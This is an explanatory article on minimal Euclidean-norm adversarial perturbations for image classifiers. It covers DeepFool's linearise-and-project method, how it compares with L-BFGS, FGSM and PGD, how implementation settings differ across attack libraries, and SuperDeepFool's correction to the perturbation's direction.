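# Minimal Euclidean-norm adversarial perturbations and their visibility in image backgrounds

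## The smallest change that alters a classifier's decision

An image classifier is a program, today usually a deep neural network, that assigns a picture a label such as "whale" or "turtle". An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture that makes the classifier return a different label, and it can be too small for a person to notice. Every picture has infinitely many such perturbations. The smallest, called the minimal perturbation, matters because its length measures how close the picture is to the point where the classifier's decision changes.

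### Images, logits and the decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a common research dataset of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. We can treat this list as a point $x$ in a space of $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions. By convention, each number runs from 0 to 1. An 8-bit file stores it in steps of 1/255, called grey levels.

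The network turns $x$ into one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, called logits. The softmax function rescales the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted label $\hat{k}(x)$ is the class with the highest logit. The gradient $\nabla f_k(x)$ lists the rate at which the logit $f_k(x)$ changes with each of the $d$ pixel values. It points in the direction in which the logit increases fastest, and backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes it efficiently.

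The logits divide the space of images into regions, each with its own label. Between the regions runs the decision boundary, which Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, define as the set of points where two different classes tie for the highest logit. The search for the minimal perturbation $r$ is then

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x), \quad x + r \in [0,1]^d.$$

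The last condition keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the result is a valid image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) states the problem without this condition and calls the minimum the robustness of the classifier at $x$.

The symbol $\|r\|_2$ is the L2 or Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Two other common norms in this field are the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The norm an attack minimises strongly affects how the change spreads over the picture.

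The length of the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label is the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the nearest point on the decision boundary. If $r$ changes the label, the straight line from $x$ to $x + r$ must meet the boundary, because the logits vary continuously along it and the label can only change where two of them tie. If the line meets the boundary before its end, a shorter $r$ would also work, so the shortest $r$ ends on the boundary (strictly, just past it). Where the boundary is smooth and the 0-to-1 limits do not interfere, the shortest $r$ also meets the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise another boundary point nearby would be closer to $x$. Several boundary points may be equally close, in which case the minimal perturbation is not unique but its length is.

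### Why the distance is hard to compute

A two-class linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so the smallest change that takes an input to the boundary is perpendicular to it and can be computed with a one-line formula. A deep network's boundary is curved, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) states that there is currently no closed-form solution for the smallest change.

Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero) show why the smallest change is hard to find. Such a network is exactly linear inside each of many polytopes, which are flat-sided cells of the input space. Extending the linear formula from the cell containing $x$ in all directions gives a flat decision boundary at a known distance from $x$. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) includes a lemma showing that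 if this boundary is closer to $x$ than the cell's walls are, its distance is exactly the size of the smallest change. The nearest point on the boundary then lies inside the cell, where the formula is valid, and no point outside the cell can be nearer. If a wall is closer, the formula can stop being valid before it reaches the boundary, and the search has to continue into other cells. With $n$ units that are each on or off, there can be up to $2^n$ combinations to consider.

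Finding the smallest perturbation is NP-hard in general. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that even approximating the minimum is hard for the L1 norm. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true minimum, where $n$ is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about nine. The theorem does not cover the L2 norm. Both hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier.

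Exact methods use a binary search over radii. At each radius, a verifier, a program that proves or refutes that the label stays the same everywhere within that distance of $x$, checks the network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) still describes this as the standard approach. These checks can require a lot of computation. According to Weng and colleagues, one query on a network with 300 hidden neurons could take hours in 2017. Verifiers have improved a lot since then, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the complexity of a complete check is still exponential in the number of neurons that behave non-linearly within the radius, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the practical limit at a few million neurons.

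For a large network, the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation can only be bounded from below and above. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no adversarial perturbation shorter than some length exists. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' certified bounds came within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum, measured in the L-infinity norm, the only one their exact solver handled directly. An attack, meaning an algorithm that looks for adversarial perturbations, gives an upper bound, because any perturbation it finds, even one described as "minimal", is at least as long as the true minimum.

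### Kinds of attack

Any attack aims to cause a large error with a small change to the input, and these goals conflict. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, sorts attacks by which of the two they hold fixed. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging perturbation within a given maximum length $\varepsilon$. A minimum-norm attack looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

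A fixed-budget attack also gives only one number for a whole test set, the share of images it flips at that $\varepsilon$, while a minimum-norm attack gives a perturbation length for each image. The single number can hide differences between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, with and without pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values. At the usual budget of 8/255, the fixed-budget attack flipped every image for both versions, so they looked equally fragile. The group's own minimum-norm attack found a median length of 0.16 without pooling and 0.21 with max-pooling. The fixed-budget attack also showed a difference at 2/255, where 9.3% of images kept their correct label without pooling and 28% with max-pooling. But one has to know which budget to try, or run the attack at many.

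An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes. With more classes, the untargeted minimum is the smallest of all the targeted minima, and *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes an untargeted method based on this, which runs several targeted attacks and keeps the shortest perturbation. In Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' attack on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, fixing the target raised the median perturbation length from 0.11 to 0.22, and the targeted runs failed on about 2% of the images.

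A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the output, but can compute a perturbation on another network, and it will often work on the target too. Searches for the minimal L2 perturbation are mostly white-box because they rely on gradients, and someone measuring a network normally has full access to it.

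### From L-BFGS to projected gradient descent

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem first, in its targeted form and with the 0-to-1 limits. They called the exact computation "a hard problem" and replaced it with a penalised one. For a target label $l$ they minimised

$$c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x + r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^d,$$

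where the loss is small when the network assigns the label $l$, and the constant $c$ sets the price of length. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. An outer search over $c$ surrounds it. The original text speaks of finding the minimum $c$ that works, which is hard to take literally, since a higher price on length gives a shorter perturbation. The restatement in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) has the search look for whichever $c$ yields the adversarial example at the smallest distance. If the loss were convex, the penalty method would recover the exact answer. Neural networks are not convex, so it gives an approximation.

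The attack worked on every sample tested. For small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about fifteen times stronger, made the digits nearly unreadable to people, yet the networks still classified about half of them correctly. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, which is why these perturbations have to be searched for rather than found by chance.

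L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a method that needs a single gradient. Let $J$ be the cost that training minimises, which is high when the network gets the true label $y$ wrong. Near $x$, replace $J$ by its linearisation, the linear function with the same value and gradient there. If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the linearised cost rises most when every value moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry:

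$$r = \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which works by adding up many small effects. If the gradient entries have average magnitude $m$, the linearised cost rises by $\varepsilon m d$, which grows with the number of values $d$ even though no single value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. In the method's best-known demonstration, a change of one grey level per value altered the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to a photograph. On MNIST, a perturbation with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a quarter of the full range, pushed a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A change that large is not minimal, although people can still read the altered digits.

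In the fast gradient sign method, the user picks $\varepsilon$, and the method does not search for the shortest change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with L-BFGS in 2015 on a CIFAR-10 network. L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds per image on a laptop and the fast method took 0.18 seconds, but the fast method's perturbations were about five times as long in the L2 norm. Part of that difference arises because the sign step is built for the L-infinity norm, and part because the method uses one linearisation over too long a distance.

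Researchers dispute how far the linearisation holds. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are so nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by tracing the linear regions along the path between an image and its perturbed version. The two images lay in different regions, and the path in the fast gradient sign direction crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict claim that both images share one linear region, but the network may still bend only slightly at each boundary. One-step attacks also succeed often enough that the gradient at $x$ must remain useful some distance from $x$. Since the gradient can change along the path, there is reason to recompute it at each step when the perturbation's length must be accurate.

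Projected gradient descent does recompute it. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each iteration takes a small sign step of size $\alpha$ and then projects the result back into the allowed set $S$, meaning that it moves to the nearest permitted point:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\big).$$

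For an L-infinity limit, the projection clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. The attack is not guaranteed to reach the highest loss, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found the peaks far apart but almost equal in height. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. These findings support using the attack to find a damaging perturbation of a given size, but they offer little evidence about the smallest one, since every peak compared lay within the same limit.

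### Why researchers measure the L2 minimum

No real attacker has to keep the L2 norm small. Someone who tampers with a stop sign to confuse a car's vision system cares whether the change works and perhaps whether anyone notices it, not about the sum of squared pixel changes. Whether people notice depends on where the change falls in the picture as well as on its L2 norm. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that the L2 model "may not seem particularly realistic in practical scenarios (at least for images)". They add that academic curiosity drove their interest in some of its wider uses more than practical application did.

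They argue for using L2 because it is a basic threat model, simple enough for both theory and experiment, and the field has not yet solved even this basic version. L2 is also geometric. The minimal perturbation runs from the image to the nearest point of the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle, so it shows where the boundary is and which way it faces, and therefore something about what the network has learned. It also provides a worst case to compare with ordinary corruptions such as noise.

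These are reasons to treat the L2 minimum as a measuring instrument, and I would not stretch them into a claim about security.

An attack used to measure robustness must be accurate, because one that returns too long a perturbation makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool because the estimates available in 2015 were either too coarse or too slow to compute. DeepFool steps repeatedly towards a linear approximation of the classifier's decision boundary.

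## How DeepFool steps to a linearised decision boundary

For a linear classifier, the linear approximation is exact, so DeepFool finds the minimal perturbation in one step. For a deep network, it repeats that step with a new approximation each time.

### The linear case

Suppose there are only two classes, and the sign of a single score decides between them:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per pixel value and $b$ is a constant. The decision boundary is the set where $f(x) = 0$. This is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat plane. A perturbation $r$ moves $x$ onto it if $w \cdot (x + r) + b = 0$, or

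$$w \cdot r = -f(x).$$

Infinitely many perturbations satisfy this equation. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|w \cdot r| \le \|w\|_2 \|r\|_2$, identifies the shortest. It implies that no solution is shorter than $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$, and that only a solution parallel to $w$ is that short. Setting $r = c\,w$ and solving for $c$ gives

$$r_* = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|r_*\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

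This is the orthogonal projection of $x$ onto the hyperplane, so the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. Each pixel value changes in proportion to its weight, which means that every value with a non-zero weight changes, wherever it is in the picture.

### Linearise, project, repeat

A deep network has no fixed $w$, but close to any given point its gradient plays the same part. DeepFool starts at the original image, $x_0 = x$. At the current point $x_i$ it computes the gradient $g_i = \nabla f(x_i)$, replaces $f$ by its linearisation, $f(x_i) + g_i \cdot r$, and applies the linear formula with $g_i$ in place of $w$:

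$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{f(x_i)}{\|g_i\|_2^2}\, g_i.$$

If $f$ still has its original sign at $x_{i+1}$, the algorithm linearises again there and takes another step. Once the sign changes, it stops and adds up the steps. In practice the points often approach the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total by $1 + \eta$, with $\eta = 0.02$ in their experiments.

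An example with two "pixel values" shows the steps at work. The function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 - 4$$

is zero on an ellipse, negative inside it and positive outside. At the starting point $(2.2, 0.6)$, which lies outside, $f = 2.28$. The gradient $(2x_1, 8x_2)$ is $(4.4, 4.8)$ there, with squared length 42.4. The first step is therefore $-(2.28/42.4) \times (4.4, 4.8)$, or about $(-0.237, -0.258)$. Repeating the calculation gives these points:

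| Steps taken | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f$ | Length of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.200 | 0.600 | 2.28 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 1.963 | 0.342 | 0.322 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 1.908 | 0.303 | 0.0090 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 1.906 | 0.302 | 0.000007 | |

The three steps add up to a perturbation of about $(-0.294, -0.298)$, which has length 0.418. The nearest point on the ellipse is about $(1.872, 0.353)$, at a distance of 0.411, so DeepFool's perturbation is 1.7% longer than the minimum.

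The last value of $f$ in the table is tiny but still positive. This $f$ curves upwards, so it lies above each of its linearisations, and every step ends slightly short of the ellipse. In exact arithmetic, $f$ would stay positive however many steps followed, so a loop that stops only when the sign changes would never finish. Multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02 moves the end point to $(1.901, 0.296)$, where $f = -0.037$. This changes the label and increases the perturbation's norm to 0.426.

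### Newton's method and the missing guarantee

Newton's method finds a zero of a function of one variable by moving from $x$ to $x - f(x)/f'(x)$, the point where the tangent line reaches zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that binary DeepFool is the same method for one equation in many unknowns. With $d$ pixel values, the linearised function is zero on a hyperplane, and DeepFool moves to the nearest point on it. Numerical analysts had already studied this version as the "normal flow method", and the authors rely on existing convergence proofs. They also describe binary DeepFool as gradient descent with an adaptive step size, because the linearisation determines the length of each step.

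DeepFool converges quickly because of its link to Newton's method. Close to a solution, the error after each step is roughly proportional to the square of the previous error, which is why $f$ falls so quickly in the table. DeepFool typically needed fewer than three iterations on the networks of 2015, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report fewer than four for more recent classifiers.

DeepFool's perturbation need not be minimal because, like Newton's method, DeepFool can converge to any zero, not necessarily the nearest. Each step is the shortest route from the current point $x_i$ to the linearised boundary, but after the first step the calculation no longer uses the original image. In the ellipse example, the first step makes up most of the perturbation, and its direction comes from the gradient at the starting point, which differs from the gradient at the boundary.

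Starting inside the ellipse produces a larger error. At $(1, 0.5)$, $f = -2$, and one step leads to $(1.2, 0.9)$, where $f = 0.68$. The sign has changed, so the algorithm stops. The perturbation has length 0.447, although the boundary is 0.350 away, and the factor of 1.02 would make it longer.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give conditions under which DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary. Roughly, a boundary point must lie close to the image, and the gradient around the image must stay large enough and change slowly enough. They note that this result does not cover the angle at which the perturbation meets the boundary, which must be correct for the perturbation to be minimal. Their correction adds a projection, which reduced the median perturbation length on CIFAR-10 from 0.15 to 0.10.

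### Choosing among several classes

With more than two classes, the label $k_0$ of the original image holds as long as its logit exceeds every other logit. Each rival class $k$ therefore has its own boundary with $k_0$, where the two logits are equal. DeepFool linearises the difference between the logits, which plays the part that $f$ played with two classes. At the current point $x_i$ it computes, for every rival,

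$$w_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{k_0}(x_i), \qquad D_k = \frac{|f_k(x_i) - f_{k_0}(x_i)|}{\|w_k\|_2}.$$

The number $D_k$ is the distance to the linearised boundary with class $k$. DeepFool selects the class $l$ with the smallest distance and steps onto that boundary:

$$r_i = \frac{|f_l(x_i) - f_{k_0}(x_i)|}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\, w_l.$$

DeepFool repeats these computations at each new point until any class other than $k_0$ has the highest logit.

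The nearest boundary does not always belong to the class with the second-highest logit, because the distance depends on both the logit gap and how quickly that gap closes as the image changes. Suppose the predicted class leads the runner-up by 1 and another class by 3, and the gradient differences have lengths 2 and 10. The distances are then $1/2 = 0.5$ and $3/10 = 0.3$, so DeepFool steps towards the other class's boundary.

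If the logits are linear, one such step gives the exact minimal perturbation. The images with label $k_0$ then form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, and the shortest way out runs straight to the nearest face. The path cannot meet another face first, because that face would then be nearer.

For a real network, the faces are curved and the polyhedron changes from one iteration to the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and write that it is "not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation". A greedy algorithm takes the step that looks best at the current point and never revises earlier steps. DeepFool can start towards one class's boundary and finish at another's, and the total perturbation then still includes the steps towards the first boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues claim the same convergence as in the two-class case only if the image starts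 close enough to one of the boundaries, and the point it converges to on the boundary may not be the nearest one.

The original algorithm is untargeted, but one could aim it at a chosen class by fixing $l$ in advance. Other researchers have used a single step of this targeted version to estimate distances to the boundary.

### The 2015 experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on networks for three datasets. For MNIST, they used a fully connected network and LeNet, a small convolutional network (one that applies the same filters across the whole image). For CIFAR-10, they used another LeNet and the larger Network in Network (NIN). For ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, they used the pretrained networks CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

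To compare networks, they divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image and averaged over a test set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\hat{\rho}_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\|\hat{r}(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

Here $\hat{r}(x)$ is the perturbation that the attack found. A value of 0.01 means that the perturbation's norm is on average one hundredth of the image's norm. Dividing by the image's norm removes the effect of the scale used to store pixels. It also makes the measure depend on brightness, because bright images have larger norms and the same perturbation therefore gives a smaller value on a bright image than on a dark one.

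The comparison covered L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method. For the latter, $\varepsilon$ was set to the smallest value that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. The target was not 100% because the method never reached that rate on some datasets, even with a very large $\varepsilon$. The table gives the relative length of the perturbations and the time per image.

| Network | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
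|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20; 110 ms | 1.0; 20 ms | 0.25; over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11; 50 ms | 0.39; 10 ms | 0.12; over 2 s |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 0.023; 1,100 ms | 0.12; 180 ms | 0.024; over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030; 220 ms | 0.13; 50 ms | 0.039; over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027; 510 ms | 0.035; 50 ms | not reported |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019; 800 ms | 0.047; 80 ms | not reported |

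The times for the four small networks come from a 2015 laptop without graphics acceleration. The ImageNet times are marked separately in the original and are best compared only with each other.

DeepFool's main advantage over L-BFGS was speed. It found perturbations more than 30 times faster, and they were between 4% and 23% shorter. This speed made it practical to measure large networks, and the DeepFool paper presents its ImageNet figures as the first of their kind.

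The gap to the fast gradient sign method looks far larger, with that method's perturbations about 25 times as long as DeepFool's on GoogLeNet, but the set-up accounts for part of that factor. DeepFool fits the length to each image, whereas the fast method used one $\varepsilon$ for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. Images that needed only a tiny change therefore still received the full amount. The choice of norm also matters. A second comparison on the four small networks used the L-infinity norm and a version of DeepFool built for it. The fast method's perturbations were then two to three times as long, compared with about 3.5 to five times in L2. DeepFool was still clearly better, but the factor of 25 reflects how the fast method was used as much as the method itself.

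GoogLeNet's value of 0.0019 is remarkably small. In an image whose root-mean-square pixel value is half the full range, it corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about a quarter of a grey level, against about six grey levels for the fast method. (The authors write that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough. Their own averages are nearer to 1/530 for GoogLeNet and 1/370 for CaffeNet.)

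A change of that size may be lost when the image is saved as an ordinary picture file, because rounding to whole grey levels removes any change of less than half a level. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) note in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that some adversarial perturbations fool a network that accepts 32-bit numbers but are too small for an 8-bit image to hold. DeepFool's shortest perturbations are therefore suited to measuring the decision boundary of the network as a mathematical function, but they do not always produce a picture file that the network would misclassify.

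The authors also compared the results by eye. In their opening illustration, both attacks make a network label a whale as a turtle. The authors describe DeepFool's changes as hardly perceptible, but they did not test this on viewers.

All of these networks are now old, and the lengths in the table are upper bounds that later attacks have undercut.

### Fine-tuning on minimal and oversized perturbations

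Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether short perturbations make better training material. They trained three copies of each of the four small networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set). One copy trained only on images perturbed by DeepFool, another only on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and the third on the original images.

DeepFool's perturbations increased the relative robustness of the MNIST networks by about 50% and that of NIN by about 40%. They also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary images. For example, the CIFAR-10 LeNet's test error fell from 22.6% to 20.0%. The fast method's perturbations reduced accuracy in all four networks. NIN's test error rose from 11.5% to 21.2%, and the MNIST LeNet's rose from 1% to 4.4%. In some cases, the fast method's perturbations also made the network less robust.

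The DeepFool paper's explanation is that the fast method's perturbations are too large. A big enough change to a handwritten "1" turns it into something like a "7", and a network trained to label it a "1" learns something false. The paper tests this by multiplying DeepFool's perturbations by two and by three before fine-tuning. Robustness fell as the multiple grew. This is good evidence because only the length of the perturbations changed, not their direction.

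The experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues does not show that longer perturbations always harm training. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported that training with the fast gradient sign method reduced test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%, but they built the perturbations into the training loss, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replaced the training images. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) reported that researchers still regarded training on projected gradient descent, a later defence that uses perturbations of a fixed size instead of minimal ones, as the most reliable approach. The gains from training on DeepFool images are also uncertain because DeepFool was used to measure them, so a network that had only become harder for DeepFool to attack would have scored well.

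In another experiment, the authors fine-tuned NIN again on perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, this time with a much lower learning rate, and measured its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. DeepFool's estimates showed that the network became less robust in the first extra epoch. The fast gradient sign method missed this drop and then overestimated the later improvement, which supports the case for measuring robustness accurately.

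### Settings in published code

Most researchers run DeepFool from a software library, and the libraries differ in ways that change the measured length of the perturbation. Papernot and colleagues cite these differences as a reason to have reference implementations, and they ask researchers to report the library version and every parameter.

The number of classes has the largest effect on DeepFool's running time, because each class it includes requires its own gradient, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. CleverHans, the library that Papernot and colleagues describe, computes gradients for ten classes by default, the predicted one and the nine others with the highest logits. Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, two other attack libraries, also default to ten. The 2015 experiments probably used a similar limit, since DeepFool took only ten times as long as the one-gradient method on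 GoogLeNet, which is hard to reconcile with computing 1,000 gradients per iteration.

A shortlist of ten classes covers all of CIFAR-10 but leaves out 990 ImageNet classes. The nearest boundary could belong to one of those, as in the example where the class with the lower logit was closer. The result would still be a valid adversarial perturbation, but longer than necessary. According to Foolbox's documentation, using a small number of classes is usually sufficient and much faster. This is plausible because a class with a very low logit would need an exceptionally steep gradient to be the nearest, but it is still a rule of thumb.

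The libraries also use different values for the overshoot, the 0.02 in the factor of 1.02. CleverHans and Foolbox keep the original value, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses 0.000001. For a linear classifier, this difference alone makes the perturbations from CleverHans and Foolbox 2% longer. The length also depends on when the factor is applied. CleverHans runs the loop until the label changes, adding a tiny constant to each logit gap so that the steps cross the boundary, and then multiplies the total perturbation by the factor. A stand-alone script on GitHub, *deepfool.py*, applies the factor inside the loop, before each check of the label, so that later steps can compensate for the extra length. On the ellipse, ignoring clipping, the first procedure gives a perturbation of length 0.426 and the second gives 0.418. A 2% difference is small compared with the gap between DeepFool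 and the fast gradient sign method, but it is half of DeepFool's lead over L-BFGS on NIN.

Clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The GitHub script does not clip, so it can return values outside this range. CleverHans clips after every step and again after the overshoot, which guarantees a valid image but can leave a step short of the linearised boundary. For example, a pixel that is already black cannot become darker, so clipping removes any part of the step that would darken it. DeepFool then needs more steps to reach the boundary. Clipping a projection also does not always give the nearest boundary point among valid images, so the perturbation can be longer than the constrained minimum even when the classifier is linear. The effect should be greatest in images with large areas of pure black or white, such as MNIST digits.

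DeepFool should also receive logits rather than probabilities. The boundary is the same for both, but the softmax flattens out when the network is confident, so a linear approximation of the gap between probabilities reaches zero much too far away. For two classes with linear logits and a gap of $z$ between them, a step computed from the probabilities is too long by a factor of $\sinh(z)/z$. At $z = 3$, where the network is about 95% confident, the perturbation is more than three times as long as it should be, and the algorithm stops there because the label has changed. Foolbox uses logits by default, and the GitHub script's instructions specify pre-softmax values.

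The cap on iterations is 50 in CleverHans, Foolbox and the GitHub script, and 100 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. DeepFool typically needs no more than three steps, so it should seldom reach either limit. When it does, CleverHans returns the image even though the label has not changed. Including such an image in the average counts a failure as a success, but leaving it out may remove the images that are hardest to attack. The average also depends on how the code handles images that the network misclassifies from the start. CleverHans searches for a perturbation that changes whatever label the network gives, while thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.deepfool* returns these images with a perturbation of length zero. GoogLeNet's test error in the 2015 experiments was 31.3%, so the choice would affect nearly a third of the images in its average.

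Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track the distance to the decision boundary during training. When DeepFool found no small perturbation, they added random noise to the image and tried again until it did. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even while the test error was still improving. Training on adversarial perturbations largely prevented the decline. They acknowledge that DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the distance, but their analysis treats the lengths of its perturbations as the true distances. Part of the decline could therefore come from DeepFool getting closer to the true minimum as the network changed, and their experiments cannot separate this effect from a real decline in distance.

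## Why DeepFool misses the minimum and how later projections correct it

We can sometimes tell that a DeepFool perturbation is not minimal without knowing the true minimum. If the decision boundary has no corners and the pixel limits do not interfere, a minimal perturbation ends on the boundary and is perpendicular to it there, so a perturbation that fails either condition is longer than necessary. A perturbation that meets both may still not be minimal, because the boundary can come close to the image in several places, and the nearest point in each place meets both conditions.

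### Testing where DeepFool's perturbations end

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran both checks on a ResNet-18 with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They first multiplied each perturbation by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and recorded how often the shortened perturbation still changed the label. If perturbations end on the boundary, the success rate should fall sharply as soon as $\gamma$ drops below 1, because any shortening should restore the original label. For DeepFool, the sharp drop came only near $\gamma = 0.9$, so many of its perturbations were about 10% too long even in their own direction. The overshoot factor of 1.02 accounts for only about 2 of those 10 percentage points. The rest probably comes from steps that land well past the boundary, where DeepFool stops because the label has changed.

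To check the angle, let $k_0$ be the original class, $l$ the new one, and

$$w = \nabla f_l(x + r) - \nabla f_{k_0}(x + r), \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{r \cdot w}{\|r\|_2\,\|w\|_2}.$$

If $x + r$ is on the boundary, $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points into the region of the new class. A minimal perturbation $r$ points in the same direction as $w$, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1. For DeepFool's perturbations, the cosine was 0.89 (about 27 degrees) on LeNet, 0.21 (about 78 degrees) on WRN-28-10, a wide residual network, and 0.14 (about 82 degrees) on ResNet-18. On the two residual networks, the perturbations were almost parallel to the boundary.

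If the boundary were flat, its distance from the image would be $\|r\|_2 \cos\theta$, and a cosine of 0.21 would mean that DeepFool's perturbation was almost five times too long. I doubt the error is usually that large, because the improved attack described below shortened the median perturbation on WRN-28-10 from 0.26 to 0.09, a factor of about three. The cosine can also be low for other reasons. These values use the gradient at the end of the perturbation, which may lie past the boundary. A ReLU network's boundary also has corners, and if the nearest point is a corner, the minimal perturbation may not be perpendicular to any of the faces that meet there. However, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also measured the angles after scaling each perturbation back to the boundary, and DeepFool's cosines still did not cluster near 1.

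That scaling uses a line search, which looks for the point along a fixed direction where the label changes, so it corrects a perturbation's length but not its direction. On four CIFAR-10 networks, three of them trained on adversarial perturbations, a line search made DeepFool's perturbations 15% to 19% shorter. On the ordinarily trained WRN-28-10, the length fell from 0.19 to 0.16, while the improved attack reached 0.09 with the same line search, so most of DeepFool's excess length on this network came from its direction. (DeepFool's length is 0.26 in the paper's main comparison on this architecture, and the difference is unexplained.)

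### SuperDeepFool's projection

SuperDeepFool, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, keeps DeepFool's steps and adds a correction to the direction. Starting from the original image $x_0$, each round works as follows:

1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the label changes. Call the result $\tilde{x}$.
2. Compute $w$, the difference between the gradients of the new and the original class, at $\tilde{x}$.
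3. Keep only the part of the total perturbation $\tilde{x} - x_0$ that is parallel to $w$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0) \cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

4. If $x_{\text{new}}$ still has the original label, start another round from there. Otherwise, stop.

A line search at the end removes any remaining excess length.

The formula in step 3 is the exact solution for a linear classifier whose boundary is the plane through $\tilde{x}$ perpendicular to $w$. If $\tilde{x}$ is on the real boundary, this plane is tangent to it, and $x_{\text{new}}$ is the point on the plane nearest to the original image. DeepFool's later steps use only the current point, but this projection starts again from $x_0$. It also helps when DeepFool starts towards one class and ends in another, because it discards any part of the earlier steps that is not parallel to $w$. However, the projection uses the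 boundary of the class that DeepFool reached, so it does not correct the choice of class.

The projection multiplies the perturbation's length by $\cos\theta$, so the perturbation can never get longer. The projection usually moves the point off the boundary, so DeepFool may have to run again.

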